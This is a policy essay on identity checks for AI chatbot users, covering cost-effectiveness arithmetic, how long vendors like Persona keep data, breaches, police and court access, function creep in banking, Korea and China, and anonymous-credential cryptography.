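Suppose an AI company checks the identity of all 1.2 billion of its users, 12,000 of whom want to do serious harm. The check blocks 10 per cent of those 12,000, or 1,200 people, but half of them get what they want from another model. The company has then collected 1.2 billion records to stop 600 people, or 2 million records per person stopped.

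Now suppose the company checks only the 60,000 people who apply for trusted access, of whom 100 want to do serious harm. Would-be offenders are more common in this group because it includes people looking for dangerous tools. The closer vetting turns away 40 of them, but 10 of those succeed elsewhere. The checks therefore stop 30 offenders, and the company collects 2,000 records for each one stopped.

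| Assumption changed | Records per offender, all users | Records per offender, trusted access |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000,000 | 2,000 |
| The check turns away half as many offenders | 4,000,000 | 4,000 |
| Nine in ten of those turned away succeed elsewhere | 10,000,000 | 15,000 |
| There are ten times as many would-be offenders | 200,000 | 200 |
| There are a tenth as many would-be offenders | 20,000,000 | 20,000 |

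The results vary too widely for any of them to be used as an estimate. The gap between the columns is more stable. Even a check on all users that permanently stopped all 12,000 offenders would need 100,000 records per offender. The gap would close only if people who want to do serious harm were about as common among ordinary users as among applicants for risky tools, and a document check caught them as often as close vetting does.

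The ratio doesn't show how many offenders each check stops in total. Checking everyone stops 600 offenders, and trusted access stops 30. If those 30 are among the 600, the company would need almost 1.2 billion extra records to stop the other 570, or about 2.1 million per offender. Checking everyone would also turn away many honest people. At the highest error rate that NIST allows for a face match, 12 million of the 1.2 billion would fail on their first attempt.

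Whether 2 million records per offender stopped is too many depends on the harm the offender would have done. If each record costs $1, counting the vendor's fee, the user's time and the risk of a leak, checking everyone costs $1.2 billion, or $2 million per offender stopped. That is far too much if the typical offender would have stolen $5,000, but worthwhile if even one of the 600 would have caused $10 billion of damage. However, a person capable of that would probably want the most dangerous tools, and so would be more likely than most offenders to be among the 60,000 people who apply for them. Checking only those applicants costs $2,000 per offender stopped.

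A check prompted by suspicious behaviour falls between the two. Suppose the company's software flags 1 per cent of users, 12 million people, and this group includes half of the 12,000 would-be offenders. If the check works as well as it did on all users, it stops 300 of them, and the company collects 40,000 records for each one stopped. This is much better than checking everyone, but it depends on the software being that good at choosing whom to flag. If it flagged people at random, the company would again collect 2 million records for each offender stopped.

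The figure of 30 offenders stopped by trusted access also depends on an unstated assumption that the company would otherwise give the risky capability to everybody. If the company would otherwise have refused everybody, the programme stops no one and gives the capability to the 60 would-be offenders who pass the vetting. The benefit then goes to the 59,900 honest applicants, who get a tool they need for their work.

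## What happens to identity records once they exist

The danger of an identity record depends on how long it exists and on whether anyone can connect it to what the person it identifies asked a chatbot. The number of records collected for each offender stopped does not account for either factor.

### Where one user's records go

Suppose Nadia uses Claude under an invented name, and Anthropic asks her to verify her identity. She photographs her passport and takes a selfie, and Persona collects both. Her prompts stay with Anthropic. Anthropic is legally the "data controller", meaning it decides what happens to the verification data and how long to keep it.

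A thief who broke into one of the two companies would get only part of Nadia's record, but Anthropic can put the parts together. Persona has to report its result for a particular account, so some reference must link that account to her passport. Anthropic's staff can also open her file on Persona's platform. Anthropic's promise not to copy the images doesn't explicitly cover the name and birth date printed in the passport.

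Persona learns that Nadia uses Claude, but it doesn't need to see her prompts. Biometric Update reported that Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, has said a company that verifies someone's identity should ideally not know what that person is doing. But Persona also verifies people for LinkedIn and Roblox, so it may know several of the services one person uses.

Nadia cannot easily find out how long her passport image will be kept. Anthropic sets the period, but its help page doesn't give a number of days. Persona's upper limit is three years. In *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026), an email exchange between Song and a security researcher, Song says that OpenAI keeps verification data for one year. OpenAI's help page on verification doesn't give the period or the vendor's name. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that they had to start the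 process before being sent to another company's website, which has its own terms.

Prompts are kept on a separate schedule. Under the consumer terms Anthropic adopted in autumn 2025, the company removed a chat from its systems within 30 days if the user deleted it, but could keep conversations that its filters had flagged for up to two years. The conversations most likely to interest the police could therefore outlast the passport image. If Anthropic has also kept the verified name, deleting the image does not make those conversations anonymous again.

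### Two versions of Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has changed what it tells users about these arrangements. Neither version of the help page is dated, but the one that covers businesses as well as individuals appears to be the later one.

| | Apparently earlier version | Apparently later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive the data | Persona and Anthropic | Anthropic and its "fraud prevention partners" |
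| What they may do with it | Provide and support verification, and improve their ability to prevent fraud | Provide and support verification and fraud prevention |
| Deletion | Persona must delete the data within Anthropic's limits and applicable law | No statement that partners must delete it |

The later version still names Persona as the company that holds the images. But it now refers to several partners instead of one, so Nadia can no longer tell from the page how many companies may handle her data. A company that "supports fraud prevention" might still use her selfie to improve its fraud detection, even though the new wording about purpose looks narrower.

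Anthropic's page no longer contains the deletion clause, a public commitment that users could quote back to the company. Its removal does not show that anyone stopped deleting data. Persona's contract may still contain the same duty, and Anthropic still says that it decides how long the data is kept. Both versions of the page allow disclosure in response to valid legal process.

### The exposure of Persona's code

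According to *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), a Persona engineer set up a test website on 4 February 2026 and mistakenly left its source maps open to the public. Source maps turn the compressed code that a browser downloads back into the readable code programmers wrote. Three researchers published their findings on 16 February. Persona's security team heard about them two hours and 40 minutes later and took the site down within another 24 minutes.

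The researchers found 2,456 files, about 53 megabytes, that anyone could have read without breaking in. The files contained code for 269 kinds of check, for comparing selfies with pictures of politicians, and for filing suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. Public records of security certificates also showed that a Persona server called "openai-watchlistdb" had been running since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI announced identity checks for developers.

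The code showed what Persona's platform could do for some client, but not what it did for OpenAI. DL News nevertheless reported that the researchers alleged users' information also went directly to government agencies. Song denied this in writing, saying that only financial institutions with their own filing credentials use the FinCEN tool and that no OpenAI data reaches FinCEN through Persona. Celeste published the denial and noted that no outsider could check it.

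The test site's name, "onyx", also raised suspicion because a surveillance tool bought by US immigration enforcement has the same name. The researchers found no reference to that tool or the agency in the code. Persona says the engineer named the site after a Pokémon.

Harris maintains that the site held no customer data and that browsers download the same code anyway, in a less readable form, so it is fair to call the incident a leak of code but not of passports. Harris also admits that Persona had no clear rule on source maps for test sites and no automatic scan to catch them. In *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, Song told Gioino (2026) that Persona hadn't considered the incident a major vulnerability.

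The incident most directly hurt Persona's junior staff. The researchers had listed names they found in code comments, and some of the people named, including recent graduates, received violent threats. Celeste removed the list.

Song also said in his emails that the OpenAI server compared a user's name, birth date and country with public sanctions lists, and stored nothing. Companies often run such searches on profiles they have not verified, including those of people who never show a passport. Song added that more than 99 per cent of matches on Persona's watchlists, across all its clients, are false, and that 20 entries cause over 40 per cent of the errors. Someone wrongly matched might benefit from showing a document, because it could clear them.

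Persona later hired a security firm, Trail of Bits, to compare its code with its public statements. *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* (Song, 2026) reports that the review took three engineering weeks. The firm confirmed that the software has a fixed three-year limit on keeping biometric data, and found no hidden channel for the police. This is better evidence than a chief executive's emails. But the reviewers did not see customers' data, and Song concedes that a company determined to hide something could do so outside the code. The review also doesn't establish what Persona does when the police have a court order, which Celeste had asked and Song had not answered.

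### The theft of Discord users' documents

In 2025, criminals seeking a ransom obtained identity documents belonging to users of the chat platform Discord. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), about 70,000 users may have had their ID photos exposed. The criminals also got names, usernames, email addresses, IP addresses, and messages to the support team, which is enough to connect a passport to the pseudonym its owner used. They did not get users' other conversations.

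SecurityWeek reported that the thieves claimed to have 2,185,151 photos, far more than Discord's count. They later reduced that figure to about 71,000, according to a blog post by the privacy company Redact, which would make Discord's count roughly right.

Discord said the attackers had compromised 5CA, a company that handled its customer service. 5CA denied that anyone had broken into its systems, BeyondMachines (2025) reported. The attackers said they had used a support agent's account, and Discord responded by cutting off 5CA's access to Discord's ticketing system. Both companies could be right, because a thief with one agent's password could have taken the documents without breaking into 5CA's systems.

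The documents were there because users had appealed against decisions about their age. An automated check can delete a passport image in seconds, but an employee reviewing an appeal needs time to look at it, and the user may have attached it to an ordinary support message. Any company that checks identities needs a way to correct mistakes, so it will always have some cases like this. Anthropic handles the problem better by having its staff view the image on Persona's platform rather than copy it into a ticket, but it can't stop a user from attaching a passport to the help form.

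### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

A year later, researchers from the security start-up Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems while testing under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. Using AI agents, they took less than 12 hours to find a way in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and administration. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* adds that, by Anthropic's account, the researchers had first tried for several days to enter its own software and failed.

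*AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that most of the data the AI startup Cathedral reached at Anthropic concerned staff, including pay details and internal messages. The systems also held business contact details for some customers and partners and basic records of user accounts, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's. Anthropic said that nobody had reached customers' prompts, Claude's replies, or the company's code or models. It had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed the access the same day. It has found no sign that anyone else used the same route.

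The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security danger and did not disclose all its testing. Cathedral says it looked at as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, a security executive whom the Post asked to review the draft report, thought that the researchers had found a real problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

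No report of the intrusion mentions identity documents. Leaving them with Persona may have helped protect them, since an intruder in Anthropic's sales software would not have found passports there. But if an account carries a verified name, a thief who copies a basic record of it learns who the user is without seeing any document.

### How the police and courts get access

Investigators can legally demand identity records from the companies that hold them. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets police use a subpoena to get a subscriber's name, address, connection times, network addresses and card numbers. The list doesn't include passport images or face scans, so investigators would normally need a judge's order to get those from an AI company. It is less clear that the Act covers a vendor such as Persona, which sells its services to businesses. If it doesn't, an ordinary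 subpoena might be enough to get the images and scans from the vendor.

The name is therefore the easiest part of Nadia's record for the police to get. Private parties can ask for it too. The Act stops an AI company from giving a user's conversations to a stranger who sues that user, but it allows the company to reveal the user's name. However, courts often demand a good reason before letting a litigant unmask an anonymous speaker.

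Investigators can also work from a prompt back to a person. In October 2025 Forbes described the first known federal warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user. An undercover agent had been talking online to a suspected administrator of child abuse websites, who mentioned two harmless ChatGPT prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. The warrant ordered OpenAI to find the account behind the prompts and hand over its details and other conversations. The agents had already identified their suspect by other means. If they hadn't, the result would have depended on what the user had told OpenAI. If the user had given an invented name, a passport check would have let investigators identify the person behind the network address.

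Courts can also stop a company from deleting records. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have erased, including those users had deleted, because the New York Times wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order stopped applying to new conversations in late September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs' lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, though what people write can still identify them. Customers with zero-data-retention contracts were unaffected because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

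In criminal cases, US investigators can require a company to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, without a judge's approval. They still need a subpoena, order or warrant to see the records. A court can forbid the company from telling the user.

### Reports that companies make themselves

AI companies also report users without a request from the police. US law requires them to report child abuse material they find to a national clearing house, and allows them to disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff may refer a user to the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

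A Canadian case shows how hard this judgement is. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over conversations about gun violence. Staff considered telling the police but saw no credible, imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI afterwards found that the killer had opened a second account, and said it would report such cases more readily. An identity check might have made the second account harder to open, and would have given the police a reliable name if OpenAI had called them. It would not have helped staff work out which of their many angry or morbid users intended violence. With a lower threshold, OpenAI will also report more harmless users, such as people writing thrillers, and verified names will make it easier for the police to find them.

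Transparency reports show how often governments ask companies for data. From July to December 2024, OpenAI received 71 requests and disclosed information about 132 accounts, according to Forbes. In the first half of 2025, it sent 75,027 reports to the child protection clearing house. The periods differ, and one person can be the subject of many reports, but OpenAI evidently passed on far more information unprompted than in response to government requests.

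The figures suggest that few users had reason to fear a government request at that time, but the data is old and mostly predates OpenAI's identity checks. The counts of requests and accounts also omit details Nadia would most want to know, such as whether the company handed over passport images and how many conversations it disclosed per account. If the police asked Persona directly for her passport, the request might not appear in Anthropic's figures.

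### What the safeguards remove

Companies that run identity checks say they have designed for these dangers by using outside storage, encryption, deletion and contracts. Each of these measures reduces some risk.

| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Storage with an outside vendor | A thief who enters the AI company and looks for documents | A vendor with documents from many clients; court orders to both companies |
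| Encryption in storage and in transit | Stolen disks and intercepted connections | Anyone with a stolen staff login; court orders |
| Short retention | Theft or seizure of old images | Copies in support tickets; orders to preserve |
| Contractual limits | A vendor that would sell or reuse the data | Thieves, courts and later changes to the contract |
| Zero data retention for prompts | Theft or seizure of past conversations | The identity record itself |

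Encryption protects identity records less than this list implies. Persona's system has to decrypt an image whenever an authorised employee opens it, so it will also decrypt the image for anyone using that employee's stolen login. The attackers in the Discord case said they had got in through an employee's compromised account.

Short retention is the most valuable of the measures, and simple arithmetic shows why:

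images on file = people checked per day × days kept

If a vendor checks 1,000 people a day and keeps one image of each for three years, a thief could steal 1,095,000 images. If it keeps them for one year, the number falls to 365,000, and if it keeps them for seven days, to 7,000. But a thief who remains undetected for 30 days can copy the 7,000 images already there and another 30,000 as they arrive, which is still only about a thirtieth of what three years' retention would expose.

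Companies could greatly reduce the harm from a breach by deleting images within days. Song says Persona already deletes most data immediately after a check, and it advises clients to do so unless regulations require otherwise. Users can't easily confirm such statements. During a short trial of Persona in early 2026, Discord told some users that Persona would store their information for up to seven days, but Song told Gioino that the company had deleted it immediately.

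A company that deletes images quickly can still recognise a banned user who comes back if it keeps a hash of the passport number, which is the same each time that passport is used. An ordinary hash would be too weak, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a thief with a good graphics card could try them all in seconds. Mixing in a secret key, stored on a separate machine, prevents this unless the thief steals the key too. The user could still return with a renewed passport, which usually has a new number, and a court could order the company to check a particular passport against its list. But a stolen list of hashes would be of little use for identity theft.

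Some checks don't require sending the image anywhere. Discord says its facial age scans never leave the user's phone, and that for documents in the Persona trial it blurred everything except the photograph and date of birth. These measures work for age checks, but a check against misuse usually requires the user's name, unless a credential can make the user accountable without it.

Legal limits on storage are harder to change than a help page. Under an Oregon statute quoted in the OpenAI forum thread, a business that electronically reads a driving licence to verify a customer's identity for a payment may not store, sell or share the details. Customers cannot waive this protection, and can sue for at least $1,000. The forum user thinks OpenAI's checks break this law, but that is doubtful because the statute is about devices that read a licence's magnetic strip or bar code, and may not cover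 a photograph. A similar rule for document-and-selfie checks would give users a legal protection they could enforce.

Companies could also keep less of what verified customers write. A passport and proof of profession already give the company a way to find a customer if something goes wrong, so it has less reason to store all her conversations as well. Anthropic currently does the opposite in its security programme, which by default requires members to let it retain their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company has introduced a system for businesses that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. If Anthropic extended that system to verified individuals, it would still know who Nadia is but would have much less to hand over about what she asked.

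## Whether identity checks spread and add to state power

If a company keeps a passport image instead of deleting it after a week, somebody may later find another use for it. Critics of identity checks call this function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper purpose that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to challenge. On this definition, part of the problem is that people may not notice the change in time to argue about it. An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that function creep is normal because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems.

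### Why a second use is cheap

The first use of an identity check has to justify the rules, the vendor, the software and the effort of getting millions of people to hand over documents. A later use may need little more than a database query. Suppose a government spends $500 million on a system, and each further use costs it $5 million. The police then think of a use that is worth $20 million to them. Nobody would have built the system for that, but now that it exists, the new use is worth $15 million more than it costs.

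Opposition also weakens as more services adopt the check. Someone who objects at the start can refuse it and lose one service. Once they have enrolled, new uses don't require another document, and to avoid those uses they would have to give up every service that depends on the check.

Cheap reuse can be good, since a record made to catch fraudsters may help find a kidnapped child. But whoever adds a use counts the $5 million and leaves out what the people on file lose. If this account is right, checks are likely to stay narrow where the law makes new uses expensive or the records no longer exist.

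OpenAI's identity check for developers at first covered advanced models and features, and it has already expanded to whole products and programmes. But identity checks for AI access are too new to show much, so older checks provide better evidence.

### American banks since 1970

American banks have reported to the government under the Bank Secrecy Act since the 1970s. The table summarises the main additions listed in FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*.

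| Year | What Congress added |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Banks must identify people who make large cash transactions, report sums over $10,000 and keep records |
| 1988 | Car dealers and people who close property sales must report large cash payments; banks must check the identity of anyone who buys a money order or similar instrument for more than $3,000 |
| 1992 | Banks must report suspicious activity, and verify and record wire transfers |
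| 1994 | Money services businesses must register |
| 2001 | Stronger customer identification, anti-money-laundering programmes at all financial institutions, and compulsory sharing of information with the government |

Congress also widened the purpose. The original Act concerned criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and in 2001 Congress added intelligence work against international terrorism.

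According to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions that year. Three smaller categories bring the total to about 28.7 million, or nearly 80,000 a day. Some 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the reports. Their staff ran 2.5 million searches with FinCEN's tool, and federal agencies with the data in their own systems ran another 61 million.

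Nearly all of this expansion was public, because Congress passed a law each time. It clearly shows spread, but it is doubtful as an example of creep in Koops's sense. The $10,000 reporting threshold fits his definition better. Prices have risen about eightfold since 1970, so banks now report transactions worth as little as about $1,200 in 1970 dollars. Congress never voted to cover such small transactions, but left the threshold unchanged as prices rose. A fixed compute threshold would similarly cover more training runs as they grow.

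The reports help investigators, who mostly use them to learn more about people they already suspect. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, searched the reports in 94 per cent of their cases, but only 11.7 per cent of their new investigations began with one. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FBI arrested 5,957 people it could connect to reports, although a connection doesn't show that the report led to the arrest.

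The 2001 law also created a procedure that would be easy to copy for AI. An investigator with credible evidence against someone can have FinCEN ask financial institutions across the country whether that person has an account. In 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people or businesses to nearly 14,000 institutions, and got 64,259 matches. Congress passed the law weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but only 58 of the requests concerned terrorism. The rest concerned money laundering, for which the law also allows requests.

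American law has no procedure for searching all AI companies for a suspect's accounts with a single request. If it did, and companies had verified the names of all their users, one request could find every chatbot account the suspect holds. Without verified names, the search would miss accounts opened under invented names.

Deregulation can lighten the burden on business without reducing the number of officials who see the records. The law firm Sidley's commentary *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN reported $10 billion in savings from deregulation while improving how it shares the reports with law enforcement.

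### South Korea's real-name rule

In 2003, a conservative party in South Korea failed to introduce a general real-name system for websites because of public opposition, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). The party then got a law that required real names only for comments on election-related sites. In 2007, after several people suffered vicious attacks online, the government extended the requirement to large websites in general.

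Users could still post under a nickname, but the site had to verify their identity first. Most sites paid a credit-rating agency to match the user's name with their resident registration number, which the state gives to every citizen. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *2010 Heon Ma 47, 252 (consolidated)* describes how the rule expanded. At first it applied to portals with at least 300,000 users a day and news sites with at least 200,000. In January 2009, a revised decree lowered the threshold to 100,000 for all types of site. The number of websites covered rose from 35 in 2007 to 153 in 2009 and 167 in 2010.

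The evidence on whether the rule reduced abuse is mixed. The regulator found that malicious comments fell only from 13.9 per cent of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0 per cent a year later. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, found a larger effect on the political forum of a major portal, where people used nicknames. The share of posts with slanderous expressions fell from 31.2 per cent in the 60 days before the rule to 22.7 per cent in the 60 days after. Over the same months of 2006, it had risen from 29.2 to 33.5 per cent. The rule made little difference on a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names.

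Cho and Kim's comparison with the previous year makes it likely that the rule caused some of the fall. But their list of slanderous expressions included a vulgar nickname for the president. If fewer people insulted the president because the police could find them, the fall is also evidence of the deterrent effect that civil liberties groups fear.

Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system*, found that slander fell in replies but not in original posts, and that people wrote fewer of both. Cho and Kim, who found no lasting drop in participation, say the 2010 study covered only ten days before and after the change. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) describes the policy as a partial success that had kept public support. Together, the studies suggest that the rule made some forums somewhat more polite.

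In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million people from two popular sites, Nate and Cyworld, AP's *SKorea* (2011) reported. The data included names and resident registration numbers. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for Internet users* said the real-name law had made the breach worse. That is only partly fair, because most large Korean sites already verified users at sign-up before 2007, as Cho and Kim point out. But the law did require sites to keep a user's verification data until six months after the post came down, so they might have to keep it forever if the post stayed up.

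The government announced plans to drop the rule after the theft, but the Constitutional Court ended it with a unanimous ruling on 23 August 2012. The judges thought that police could usually trace offenders through network addresses, and that the rule treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers. They also saw a significant risk that the police would ask for the data and use it for other purposes, and they noted that Koreans were moving to foreign sites that the rule didn't reach. YouTube had switched off uploads and comments for its Korean site, and users got round this by changing their country setting.

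The election rule, the oldest part of the system, remained in force for eight years after the 2012 ruling. The Constitutional Court of Korea struck it down in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). Identity checks for online games and mobile phones also remained after the 2012 ruling, according to APC, a network of digital rights groups.

Korea fits well with the part of the function-creep argument that says identity checks are easy to extend once they exist. The verification agencies were already in business, so covering another hundred websites cost little. Korea fits less well with the claim that opposition fades once checks are in place, because the rule's opponents kept fighting after it took effect, and three users and an online newspaper brought the case that ended it.

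### China's network identity

China requires AI companies to verify their users. Its rules on "deep synthesis" cover software that generates text, images or sound. Under Article 9, companies can verify users by mobile number, identity card number, business registration code or the state's online identity service, and must not let unverified users publish information (ETO AGORA, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*). In *Artificial Intelligence in China*, DLA Piper interprets the article more strictly, as a duty to verify users before giving them the service at all.

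The state's own identity service came into general use later. The China Media Project dates the first public version of the service's app to June 2023. A draft regulation followed in July 2024 and drew more than 17,000 comments, by the government's count. The final version took effect on 15 July 2025. Users register with a national identity card and a face scan, and receive an "internet code" of letters and digits with no readable personal details, according to *New measure to ensure online safety* (Wang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

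Officials argue that the system protects privacy. If a user signs up with the code, the website should not ask for further identity details in plain text, according to Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*. This is a benefit, because the hackers could not have stolen 35 million registration numbers from Nate and Cyworld if the sites had held only codes.

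The code protects users from companies much better than from the government. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, developed the app and helped write the regulation. A central service that confirms logins can record which sites a person uses unless its design prevents that. Whoever controls the service could also cut a person off from many sites at once. The human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 (2025) warned that the draft regulation would further restrict free expression and hinder human rights defenders' work.

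The Chinese government describes its cyber ID system as voluntary, according to The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns* (2025). But people who decline the ID code still have to identify themselves to an AI company in another way, such as with a phone number, which Chinese phone companies register to a verified person.

China is a poor test of function creep because the authorities never promised a narrow system, but it does show how little extra work a second use can take. The Chinese design for tracing AI agents to their owners, described earlier, also starts with a face check run by the Ministry of Public Security, so its designers did not have to build one.

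### People the check turns away

As more services require an identity check, people who fail it lose access to more of them. Korea's rule shut out foreigners and many Koreans abroad because they had no resident registration number. The court said this effectively denied them any freedom of expression. AI companies that accept passports from many countries exclude fewer people, but they still exclude the roughly 850 million who have no official ID.

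Identity checks can also exclude people whose documents come from the wrong country. OpenAI accepts only documents from supported countries, which leaves it unclear whether a Russian engineer living in Berlin could pass. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user asked whether a Russian passport rules a person out wherever they live. Another replied that Russia is not a supported country and that the advice on OpenAI's help page is in effect to try it and see. The engineer would have to submit her passport to find out whether OpenAI accepts it.

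The check also refuses some people by mistake. At NIST's upper limits, one genuine document in ten and one rightful owner's face in 100, and if the two kinds of error are independent, the share of genuine applicants who fail at the first attempt is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9 per cent

Of 60,000 genuine applicants, about 6,540 would fail, though a good vendor should do better. A second attempt helps if the cause was glare on the passport. If all failures were random like this, only about 78 of the 60,000 would fail three times in a row. But software that doesn't recognise an unusual document will probably reject it every time, and then only a human reviewer can help.

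Appeals differ between companies. Anthropic lets users try again and then offers a form, while some developers who use OpenAI's API have complained that they got no second attempt after a failed scan. European data protection law gives people a right to human review when software alone makes a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. This right would probably cover a security researcher who loses a tool she needs for work, but not someone who wanted to try a new image feature.

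Governments can also use identity records to exclude people. Anthropic responded to the June 2026 order against foreign nationals by shutting out everyone, which gave American customers a reason to object too. With nationality records, the company could have cut off only foreigners, most of whom cannot vote in the United States. That would have spared Americans but made the order easier to keep in place.

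### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A second dispute between Anthropic and the US government concerned surveillance directly. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

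Courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to a November note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

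The dispute was about how the government may use a model it buys, not Anthropic's customer records, so it is no evidence that officials wanted customers' identity documents. The refusal also does not prove that the government planned mass surveillance, since a military might object on principle to a supplier deciding which lawful tasks its software may perform.

The case matters for identity records because it shows that setting conditions on the government can seriously harm a company. AI companies say they will hand over user data only in response to valid legal demands, but a company that fears losing government business may be less willing to dispute whether a demand is valid. A statutory limit would protect users better because it would not depend on the company's willingness to resist.

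AI also removes a practical limit on surveillance, which is the time it takes people to read. At ten seconds a message, 1.25 million people would have to work 40 hours a week to read the 18 billion messages that ChatGPT users were sending each week in mid-2025. A model can sort through text on that scale, and if identity checks have already linked accounts to verified names, it can return a list of people rather than usernames. The government would still need a legal way to get the messages.

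### What has kept checks within limits

Defenders of identity checks can reply that laws and courts have often kept such systems narrow. Korean courts struck down the general rule requiring identity checks on large websites but left the same law's narrower rule for message boards run by public bodies. The Constitutional Court upheld the narrower rule by five votes to four in 2022, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The majority relied on the rule's limited reach, while the four dissenters thought that people need anonymity most when they discuss public affairs. India's Supreme Court also stopped banks from requiring the national biometric identity number.

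Expiry dates can work too. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress put an expiry date on section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism and spying investigations. Congress renewed the power several times, banned the bulk collection of phone records under it in 2015, and let it lapse in March 2020, except for investigations already under way. The banking part of the same law was to end only if Congress voted to end it. Congress never did, and banks still have to identify their customers under it.

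The two powers differed in other ways, so the expiry date may not explain everything. Section 215 had also become notorious after Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection in 2013. Congress had renewed it before then, when the public did not know how the government was using it. An expiry date therefore needs an independent overseer who can find out how officials use a power and publish enough for legislators to judge it.

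Limits on how personal data may be used have held up well in ordinary times but less well in emergencies. American law normally forbids the Census Bureau to give out information about individuals. In 1942 Congress suspended that protection for the war, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The protection returned after the war. Someone who gives an AI company her passport today has to consider how a frightened legislature might allow it to be used in ten years.

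Deleting identity records also protects against a later government lifting limits on their use. Britain passed a law for national identity cards in 2006, and a new government repealed it in 2010 and destroyed the register, though it kept compulsory cards for many foreign residents. Only about 15,000 people had the national cards, so the reversal disrupted few lives, as one would expect from the function-creep argument. A later government that wanted the register back would have to pay to rebuild it and persuade everyone to enrol from the beginning.

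## Whether users can be held to account without being named

Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on ways for a service to enforce its rules without learning who its users are. In 1985 David Chaum proposed that people deal with each organisation under a different pseudonym. In a passage that Privacy Guides (2025) quotes, he claimed that "even conspiracy of all organizations and tapping of all communication lines" could not connect one pseudonym to another. If that holds for AI, companies could limit what people do, and ban them, without asking for a passport or compiling a register that a later government could misuse.

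### Signing a message without seeing it

Chaum's blind signature lets an issuer sign a message it cannot see. In an example with small numbers, the issuer's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its secret key is 7. All arithmetic is modulo 33, meaning only the remainder after dividing by 33 counts.

1. Ana's phone picks a random message, 17, and a random blinding number, 2. It computes 17 × 2³ = 136, which leaves 4, and sends the 4 to the issuer.
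2. The issuer establishes that Ana is entitled to a token, for example because she has paid. It signs the 4 with its secret: 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves 16.
3. The phone divides 16 by the blinding number and gets 8, the signature on 17.
4. Ana gives a service 17 and 8. The service computes 8³ = 512, which leaves 17, so the signature is genuine.

The issuer has seen 4 and 16, and the service has seen 17 and 8. Even if they share these numbers, they cannot match the pairs, because another message with a different blinding number could also have produced 4.

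Privacy Pass, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses tokens that don't identify the user. Each token contains a random string that a service accepts only once. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that an AI platform could give each logged-in user 100 tokens an hour, and websites could then limit requests from the user's agent without knowing whose it is.

Once Ana has her tokens, nobody can cancel them without changing the issuer's key for everyone. She is also anonymous only among people whose tokens the issuer signed with the same key. An issuer that secretly used a separate key for Ana would recognise every token she spent, which is one reason the IETF's description of the system addresses whether issuers use keys consistently.

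### Proving one fact from a signed document

A token shows only that the issuer approved somebody. An anonymous credential can also carry facts, such as a name, a birth date and a country, which the issuer signs together. If a user showed the signature itself, she could still hide her name, but the signature would be unique, so two services could compare signatures and learn that they had dealt with the same person.

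With a zero-knowledge proof, a user's phone proves that she holds a document with a valid signature from her government, and that the birth date in it makes her at least 18. The phone does not send the document or the signature. It uses fresh random numbers for every proof, so two proofs from the same document look unrelated.

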